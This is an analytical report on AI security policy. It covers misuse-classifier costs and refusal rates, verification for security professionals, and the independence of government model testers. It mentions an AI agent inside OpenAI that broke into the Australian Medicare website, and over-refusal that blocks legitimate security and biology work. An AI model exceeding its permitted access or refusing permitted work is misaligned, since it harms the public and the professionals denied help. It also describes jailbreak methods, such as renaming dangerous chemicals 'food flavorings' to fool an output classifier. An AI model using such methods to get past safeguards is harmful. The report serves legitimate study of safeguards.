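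They found that overseers had usually intervened because they thought the market would not protect outsiders. More than 89 million Americans, for example, live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, but a site's owner doesn't bear all the harm of an attack on it. In electricity and card payments, one careless company could endanger all the others. Health rules protected patients, who can't inspect a hospital's computers.

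The rules worked by making good security more profitable or bad security more expensive. Contractors that met the standard could bid for government work, while companies under compulsory rules faced penalties or public exposure. Mitch and colleagues concluded that either approach needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and consequences for failure. Where one was weak, the rest suffered:

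- The electricity industry's voluntary standards had gaps in compliance until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, after a huge blackout.
- The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.
- Chemical sites worked with cybersecurity guidance that officials had not updated in more than a decade, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

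The study offers four options for AI. Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, backed by inspections, government break-in tests and rising penalties. The government could instead buy only from developers that meet its standards. The industry could certify its own members. Or companies could regulate themselves, with officials contributing intelligence, testing and vetting. Mitch and colleagues rate the first option highest for both security and burden on industry. They don't pick one of the four, because the best choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

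They found little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they could compare how the rules operated but not how many thefts the rules prevented. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers.

The United States is closest to the fourth option, which is likely to produce uneven security, according to the study. Government purchases are probably too small an incentive to change that. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, a tiny fraction of what an SL5 site might cost. A legal duty to protect against foreign states would be a stronger incentive, but it would be unfair to developers unless it came with the vetting, intelligence and testing that only the government can provide.

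### Slower defenders and concentrated power

Heavy security could hurt the people it is meant to protect. A water utility, for example, can't use a model kept on a network with no outside connection. Requiring SL5 for every model that is good at hacking would stop the trusted partners from using those models to find flaws in their own systems. Mitch and colleagues add that strict rules could slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

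Nevo replies that the country should build the means to reach SL5 without immediately using them on every model. Building them doesn't in itself slow anyone down, and a developer could keep selling a model at a lower security level until its abilities justified a higher one. This answers the objection only until someone has to use SL5, when officials would have to compare the harm of cutting defenders off from the model with the harm of a theft. For a model that can break into hospitals' systems, theft looks worse, because the thief would have it without safeguards while the hospitals would still have their security flaws. For a model only slightly better than what anyone can download, isolation would achieve little.

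The other worry is that expensive rules give more power to the companies that can afford them, and may keep smaller ones out of the market. Belfield proposes applying strict rules only above a threshold of training computation that very few companies can reach, but acknowledges that this works less well if better algorithms make frontier models cheaper to train.

Power may also become concentrated among the people inside the secure site. If only a few dozen people can access the weights, in a government-owned building, outsiders are unlikely to notice what those people do with the model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want security standards to protect a model's integrity as well as its secrecy, so that nobody can secretly change whom it serves. Requiring two people for sensitive operations helps against a single rogue employee, but not against a group acting on its leaders' orders. Belfield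 suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in heavily guarded facilities, which would give several governments a say but put the most capable models in even fewer places.

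## What misuse safeguards cost to run

Misuse safeguards cost more to run as a model receives more requests, because classifiers have to check every request to find the dangerous ones. Protecting model weights costs roughly the same however many people use the model. Developers pay for the computing and for the staff who keep the classifiers up to date. Users are inconvenienced when a classifier blocks a harmless request.

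### How a classifier adds to every request

When a chemistry student asks a chatbot how to clean up an acid spill, the question may go through two classifiers. An input classifier first scores how dangerous the question is. If the score is low, the main model starts writing, and an output classifier updates its own score after every token. If that score crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Otherwise the student reads the answer as it appears and doesn't notice the checks.

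Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this design at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The title refers to a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects, which another model used to produce training examples for the classifiers. Both classifiers were language models, and each processed text that the main model was also processing. The developer therefore paid to run three models instead of one, even for a harmless question about an acid spill.

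The prototype classifiers were hard to break but almost unusable, because they were as large as the model they guarded and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. With these classifiers, Sonnet blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

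They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This is a rough estimate because it rests on about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When the team used rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

Engineers increased the system's computing use in response to new attacks before finding ways to reduce it. Attackers had told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which fooled an output classifier that checked answers without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing.

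The team had a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass only about 10% of it to a better one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computing to about 28% of what the first generation needed.

The team then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reuses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests danger. It averages over several tokens, so one alarming word doesn't trigger it. In their example, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

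In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed only 3.5% as much computing as the first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the first generation's 23.7%, since 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

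The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. Testers attacked the final system for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. But experts outside the paid testing programme had found universal jailbreaks in the previous version, so the result may depend on who was attacking.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison the previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

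Developers of Google's Gemini have studied the same approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used a first check that needed little computation to reject most candidates and ran more demanding checks only on the doubtful ones.

### The bill on $10 billion

Two other published figures are higher than 1%. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some models, inference being the work of running a trained model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reported that in some recent launches, a model that reasons about whether content breaks the company's rules had used up to 16% of total computing. That model also checks images and video and covers subjects such as self-harm, so OpenAI's figure includes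 much more than weapons. The figure is probably also a peak, because OpenAI often starts with strict rules and heavy checking and adjusts them after launch.

The table shows what each figure would mean for a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models before adding safeguards.

| Published figure | What it measures | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (Anthropic, early 2025) | Addition to running costs, for chemical weapons classifiers | $2.37 billion |
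| Up to 16% (OpenAI, October 2025) | Share of total computing, for safety reasoning on text, images and video | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Close to 5% (Amodei, January 2026) | Share of total running costs, for bioweapon classifiers on some models | About $530 million |
| Roughly 1% (Anthropic, early 2026) | Addition to running costs, for the cheaper classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | About $100 million |

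A percentage of the total cost is slightly more than the same percentage added to the other costs. If the other costs are $10 billion, safeguards at 5% of the total cost $530 million out of $10.53 billion, while adding 5% would cost $500 million.

Amodei's 5% and the 1% both came from Anthropic in the same month. He may have been thinking of older classifiers or cheaper models. The percentage depends heavily on how much the guarded model costs to run. A classifier that costs 10 cents per thousand requests adds 1% to the cost of a model that runs at $10 per thousand, but 10% to one that runs at $1. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure for the classifiers on Fable 5.

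Customers don't see the cost of running misuse safeguards as a separate charge. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, although Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. The developer either accepts a lower profit or spreads the cost across all customers.

Amodei worries that competitors will remove their classifiers to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them. Cheaper classifiers reduce that incentive. By removing them, a developer of this size would save $530 million a year at his cost estimate but only $100 million at the lower one, a small gain for risking a disaster with its own product.

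### A million harmless requests a day

Wrong refusals are harder to price than computing. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million is dangerous, it receives 1,000 dangerous requests and 999,999,000 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests would stop about a million of them, or about 1,000 for each dangerous request it stops, even if it catches every dangerous one. The nuclear classifier described earlier had the same problem.

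The service would wrongly block about 500,000 requests a day at a rate of 0.05%, and about 3.8 million at 0.38%. If each wrongly blocked request wastes two minutes of the user's time, a million of them a day would waste about 33,000 hours.

Whether blocking the 1,000 dangerous requests is worth the inconvenience to other users depends on what those requests could lead to. Making a million people rephrase a question is reasonable if it stops a serious attempt at a biological weapon, but hard to justify if it only withholds information that is in any university library.

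A developer can block fewer harmless requests by raising the threshold, but then more of the dangerous ones get through. It can also send doubtful requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, which Anthropic does with Fable 5.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A rate of 0.1% across all users could mean almost no refusals for people writing emails but frequent ones for a toxicologist.

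### Fable 5 and the security professionals

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can include many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above. When the safeguards triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. The classifiers covered hacking in a broad sense, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model.

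Some customers worked almost entirely in those areas. CovertSwarm, a company that breaks into clients' systems with their permission, complained in *Claude Fable 5* that for security work "that 5% is the job". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in early tests Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cyber and biology filters "quite sensitive" but described Anthropic's use of them as consistent. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's technical documentation that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so a security team that switched to Fable 5 gained little for that part of its work.

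The classifier that Anthropic added before bringing Fable 5 back in July blocked more than 99% of attempts at the jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal, but it also caused more wrong refusals. Anthropic said these came up during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained about restrictions before the withdrawal. The new classifier probably made matters worse for them.

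If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the extra refusals prevented little harm, though they helped get the product back on sale.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
- It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing code that exploits a flaw. It plans to do so until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.
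- It allows many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution.
- It means to allow debugging, repairing known flaws and analysing malicious software, so any blocks there are usually mistakes.

Telling users about a block can lead to more wrong refusals. Anthropic at first kept some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible, then apologised and started notifying users. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But customers who don't know about a safeguard can't tell that it caused a poor answer, or complain about it.

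Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a new version had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, although the system still redirected professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design. In September, Fable 5.1 cut false alarms on cybersecurity by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that addressing customers' complaints this way could become part of every new release.

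### Letting professionals through

Developers often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is legitimate. A penetration tester and a criminal may both ask how to move from one computer on a hospital's network to another, but only the tester has the hospital's permission. Developers can therefore check who is asking and relax the classifiers for people they approve.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026. They apply to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

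| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids or payment systems | None, because each review is in depth and involves the US government |

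Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details. For Red Team Access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, evidence of recent client work and two testers with professional certificates. It also has to run background checks and use devices it controls.

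In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the programme with the checks banks must make on their customers. Both tie activity to a known person or company, which makes abuse easier to trace. But an approved account is worth stealing, which helps explain why Anthropic makes applicants replace their access keys at least every seven days.

Applicants pay no fee, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's programme page. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reported that the company uses an outside provider, Persona, to check identity documents. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what it pays for this. At an assumed $2 each, 100,000 checks would cost $200,000. Reviewing the harder applications costs more. If each took a specialist six hours at $150 an hour, 1,000 of them would cost $900,000.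 Both sums are a tiny fraction of the computing bill.

Applicants probably bear most of the burden, since they have to complete paperwork, add security measures and wait weeks for approval. A security company needs an additional approval for each service it offers to clients. Anthropic warns that even after approval, its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

### The people behind the classifiers

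Policy specialists have to decide what a classifier should block and keep revising the list. For the August biology update, Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. A newly discovered jailbreak can require much of the same work at short notice.

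Anthropic hasn't said how many people do this. If a developer employed 200 specialists at an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $100 million a year. That is as much as the classifiers' computing costs in the cheapest row of the table. As computing gets cheaper, staff may become the larger expense.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, are cheap by comparison. In the 2025 test of Anthropic's prototype, 183 active participants put in an estimated 4,720 hours, and the company paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The rate was low because Anthropic paid mainly for successful answers, so most attempts earned nothing. The $95,000 excludes the pay of employees who designed the test and assessed 113 reports. Anthropic's round-the-clock monitoring for jailbreak reports probably costs much more, since each position would cost about $1.2 million a year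 to staff, like the incident desk described earlier.

Investigators also need records, because an attacker can spread a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests. So since June, Anthropic has kept all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Storage itself is cheap. A billion requests a day at 100 kilobytes each would add up to three petabytes in 30 days, and storing that much at 2 cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $60,000 a month.

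The greater drawback is reduced confidentiality. A law firm or hospital may have chosen its supplier because that supplier kept no customer data. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looks at the data and not to use it for training. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the 30-day retention period matches the review period in EO 14409, and suggested that customers might now connect safety monitoring with government access. The order gives officials early access to models, not to customers' conversations, so the connection is weak, but a cautious customer may still ask about it.

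To address this, Anthropic plans to let large customers store the records on systems they control, where its software can check them automatically. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described this option as still on the way. Until it arrives, some approved security customers can keep their existing exemptions from data storage. The cost of the safeguards also includes building the new system and each customer's work to connect to it.

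### Cheaper checks, wider coverage

The extra computing needed to guard a given subject fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. But Anthropic measured the lower figure on classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. By June 2026 its classifiers also covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation. Hacking is especially difficult to guard against because people often use these models for programming, and a request to repair a login page can look much like a request to break into one.

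Almost all the computing in the cheaper design goes to the second classifier, so the cost rises with the share of traffic that the probe passes on. If wider coverage raised that share from 5.5% to 25%, an overhead of 1% would become about 4.5%, an increase from $100 million to $450 million on the $10 billion bill. That is still less than a fifth of the cost at the 2025 rate, so the computing cost has probably fallen overall, even with the wider coverage.

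Refusals have become more common. Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of requests at the start of 2026, and by June Fable 5's safeguards were interrupting up to 5% of sessions. Updates in August and September reversed part of that increase, and later models can benefit from the same improvements. But when a model gains a dangerous new ability, a developer in a hurry to release it has good reason to block the whole subject first and work out how to allow harmless requests later. People who work in that field then wait longest for the model, even though it would help them most.

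## Secrecy and the independence of government testers

Most figures on how well misuse safeguards work come from the companies that sell them. Government testers are the obvious people to check these figures, but they aren't fully independent either. They need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, and they depend on politicians for their budgets and for permission to publish.

When a government tester reports finding no serious weakness in a new model's safeguards, the safeguards may be strong. It is also possible that the testers had the model for only two days, had no copy without safeguards, or found a weakness that the developer or a minister asked them to leave out. The press release could be the same in every case. Readers rarely know how long the test lasted, what access the testers had and who approved the report, so they usually can't tell whether the test was sound.

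There is no public evidence that either CAISI or UK AISI has changed a finding to please a company or a politician, but outsiders would struggle to tell if one had.

### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

The American centre lost two directors in four months. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, took the job in April and lost it after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, the Associated Press reported in a November story carried by ABC News.

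In October the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI. The same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

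Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. That makes it harder to check than an open transfer would be. With a formal order, Congress would know who may instruct the testers and who approves their reports. Under an informal arrangement, an employee who gets conflicting instructions from the Commerce Department and the White House may not know which to follow, and there may be no record of either.

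### What the centre stopped publishing

In June, officials including Cairncross told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put EO 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Concern was growing at the time that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

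Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

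The Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications includes several from after June, such as the joint study of Kimi K3 with the British and an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the centre completed on July 8. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The centre has also kept producing guidance, including a draft on measurement methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

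The list includes no assessment of an American model since June, but the gap seems to have begun well before the June directive. The last report devoted to an American model appears to be a joint test with the British from late 2024, yet the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The public was seeing only a small part of its work even before the White House intervened.

Security is probably not the only reason the centre treats the two countries' models differently. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals little, whereas a detailed account of what an unreleased American model can attack might help criminals. But a one-page summary without technical detail would meet that concern, and the centre has not published those for American models either. Officials who wanted to spare American companies embarrassment would produce the same pattern.

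### Closer to the White House

Critics of the new reporting lines fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

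Others think that being near the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, which would help a body with only $10 million a year. They have a point, because the centre's reports can protect people only if decision-makers read them, and the White House can tell other agencies to lend it staff and computers and share secret information with it. But the White House can use the results without controlling their publication. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press used as a comparison, is also part of the executive branch, and it publishes its crash test data.

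The dispute over Fable 5 shows what the public loses through secrecy. The public heard of CAISI's favourable view of the model's safeguards only from Anthropic, which stood to benefit from it, and CAISI has published no assessment that would settle the dispute.

### What UK AISI publishes, and what it can't demand

UK AISI is more open. It has published hacking results for named OpenAI models, and its report on the July incident named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved and described UK AISI's own mistakes. It also publishes industry comparisons, including one that companies selling access to closed models have no reason to welcome. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

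UK AISI's work on safeguards is harder to follow. Much of what outsiders know about its jailbreaks comes from the developers' posts and model documentation. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for disclosing some unflattering results, but they chose the wording and the amount of detail. UK AISI does not appear to publish a record of what it has left out at a developer's request, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

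Testers are right to withhold some information. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer had fixed it would help criminals, and developers wouldn't share the design of their safeguards if they expected testers to publish it. Security researchers who find ordinary software flaws often tell the company privately and publish after a deadline of perhaps 90 days. A similar rule for jailbreaks would let a developer delay bad news but not suppress it, although a flaw in the basic design of a safeguard might take longer to fix.

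UK AISI has no legal right to see a model before its release or to get a copy without safeguards. Like anyone else, it can download open weights and buy access to a finished product. When the White House asked developers in September to let American agencies test first, the British had no legal right to early access and depended on the US government changing its mind.

This affects what gets published. Testers may hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model they want to see. They also need the developer's help for the most informative tests of a closed American model, and the developer can attach conditions. Both governments can test a Chinese open-weight model without permission and publish whatever they find, which helps explain why the public record is fullest on such models.

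Still, the lack of a legal right hasn't silenced UK AISI. It kept testing OpenAI's models with safeguards disabled after becoming known for breaking safeguards, so at least one company has not punished it for finding flaws.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

The White House has asked companies to arrange more of their own checking. The September accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up for its frontier models:

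- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, with attention to hacking, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company repairs what they find.

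Suppose a software update stops a classifier from reading a model's answers. The company's monitoring should show a sudden drop in blocked answers. If nobody notices, the internal team should discover the fault when it tests the monitoring. If the team misses it too, the outside auditor may find it. If the repair is slow, the board committee can ask managers why.

This is a sensible design, and companies already use similar layers to check their financial accounts. But in Mascellino's account, the reports go no further than the board, and no layer requires a company to tell the government or the public what an auditor found. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their word, ABC News reported. The signers did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged that it may eventually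 make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) summarized the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The outside auditor is the most promising of the four layers and also the easiest to weaken. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. It can also ask the auditor a narrow question, such as whether a control exists rather than whether a skilled attacker can get past it. An investor might sue a listed company that advertised audits it never had, but that would enforce a safety promise only indirectly.

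Federal agencies partly filled the reporting gap in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. The last three are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. These are voluntary too. The agencies are asking companies to be more open about their failures than CAISSI has been about its tests of American models.

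### Who pays, who sees secrets and who decides

Several proposals would make the checking more independent. They differ a good deal in whom they make it independent of.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sees secrets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | The government, mostly through existing Pentagon contracts | The centres' cleared staff | Federal agencies |
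| Published criteria for trusted partners | The government, at little cost | Nobody needs to | Officials and developers, under public rules |
| OpenAI's plan for a stronger federal centre | Congress for the centre, developers for their auditors | The centre's staff and, to some extent, certified assessors | The developer |
| Evaluators placed inside companies | Not settled | The evaluators, including secrets about unreleased models | The developer, unless a law provides otherwise |
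| A law with power to block releases | Congress for the government's testers | Government testers | The government |

The research centres in the first row, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to designate some of them to assess frontier models. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before the government uses them. The federation accepts that another step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

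A second set of experts could catch mistakes the NSA makes in applying its own standard. For example, the NSA might rate a model as harmless because its test stopped too early, and an assessor could repeat the test with more time. But the assessors would still depend on the Pentagon, which would choose them. The testers lack independence from the government as well as from developers. Anthropic, which spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon, might reasonably doubt that a Pentagon contractor would judge its models without pressure.

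The federation's other, more modest proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A water utility could then see that it qualifies because of the number of people it supplies, even if it has never bought anything from a frontier developer. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, particularly while the framework for the reviews remains unpublished, but they would not show whether a model's test was sound.

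### OpenAI's plan for a stronger centre

On the day Trump signed EO 14409, OpenAI published a much more ambitious plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. The centre would get classified computers, faster hiring, and staff and data from other agencies. Once it was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release.

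CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire outside auditors every year, and organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess their technical work.

The best part of the plan is that it would require the developer to publish the findings, so an official could not suppress them by telling the centre to stop issuing reports. How well this worked would depend on who approved the deletions, since developers would have a strong incentive to label awkward results as trade secrets.

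Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) criticises the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission is "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". That may be enough for most risks, but neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. The deadline also weakens the rule when the centre is busy. If three developers submitted models in the same week and the centre could finish only one evaluation in time, the other two models could go on sale untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

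Khan also questions the private auditors, because they would depend on fees from the companies they audit and hardly anyone is yet qualified to do the work. Certified private assessors make sense when a government has thousands of products to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, probably sooner and with less conflict of interest. That seems right for now, although the workload would grow if each new version of a model needed its own assessment.

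Developers could influence the results by helping to design the tests, as well as through money. OpenAI wants the centre to develop its methods together with developers, who know the technology best. But whoever chooses the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. A hacking test that allowed only an hour per task, for instance, would make a model that needs three hours look safe. Khan accepts that the centre needs the industry's help, but proposes that the centre publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over them.

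The centre would need to recruit from the same companies, because few other people have the skills. Khan therefore wants rules that keep new employees away from decisions about their old employers. A researcher's past job can make them too friendly to a company and, if Khanna's explanation of Burns's removal is right, can also make the White House suspicious of them. OpenAI's proposals for the centre include no fixed term for the director, so they would not have protected Burns.

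### Evaluators inside the companies

A test before release covers a finished model for a few weeks and misses what a developer does with models it never sells. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website was running inside OpenAI, and an evaluator based at the company with access to the logs might have noticed it sooner than OpenAI did.

In other industries, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank supervisors keep teams at the largest banks. Anthropic has told investors that it will host outside evaluators even if its competitors don't. But a company that volunteers to host evaluators can also ask them to leave, and the value of the arrangement depends on whether they may report a problem without the company's approval.

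Resident evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share the engineers' assumptions, so their employer would have to rotate them. They would also learn more trade secrets than visiting testers do, and anyone with broad access to a developer's systems is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive.

### What only a law can change

Congress could give testers a right of access that survives a dispute with the developer or a change of mind in the White House, which neither an accord nor a contract can do. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, implies funding for the centre of roughly $100 million a year, according to Khan. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, based on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the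 release of a model that failed its tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's newest models without any such law.

OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal centre can do its job, developers may face neither for some years. California's SB 53 is already in force, but there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers the federal centre would test for.

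A power to block releases would also make the testers' independence more important. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would have a stronger reason to pressure the centre, as would a president with friends or enemies in the industry. If the White House can remove a director after four days, then in practice it holds the power to block a model. A law would need to protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, require written reasons for each decision and let developers appeal.

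As a much smaller first step, Congress could require the centre to publish a short entry for every test, listing the model's name, the dates, the kind of access, the subjects covered, and whether a company or an official had asked for anything to be left out. Entries for unreleased models could wait until launch. The entries would not give an attacker a usable technique, and they would let readers distinguish a two-day test of a finished product from two months of testing on a copy without safeguards.

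## The total cost and why it is underestimated

No government or frontier developer appears to have published the total cost of their cooperation on security. A few parts have a known monetary cost, such as the budget of the American testing centre. For others, the public knows only a number of days or a percentage of blocked requests, which cannot be added to a budget. This makes it hard to test the claim that people underestimate the total, but it is still possible to work out which costs are missing from the public figures and roughly how large they might be.

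| Kind of cost | Who pays | What figures exist | What nobody has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off work | Developers, and taxpayers for secure computers and buildings | A $9 billion request for chips for US spy agencies, mostly for intelligence work | What it cost Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, or what a site secure against leading states would cost |
| Running costs | Developers and taxpayers | Classifiers at about 1% to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models; $10 million a year for CAISSI and roughly $80 million for UK AISI | Developers' staff costs, and what the NSA and NNSA spend on testing AI |
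| Delay | Developers, their customers and defenders waiting for a model | Lengths of time only: 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Fable 5 | Sales lost for good, and flaws that defenders found later than they could have |
| Lost usefulness | Mostly customers | Interruptions in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch | Customers' wasted time, and how many went to a competitor |
| Exposure | Developers and governments | None | Leaked secrets and lost bargaining power |

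The 18 days for Fable 5 followed a government order, so strictly speaking they resulted from compulsion. They are still relevant because a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider what officials might do if it refuses.

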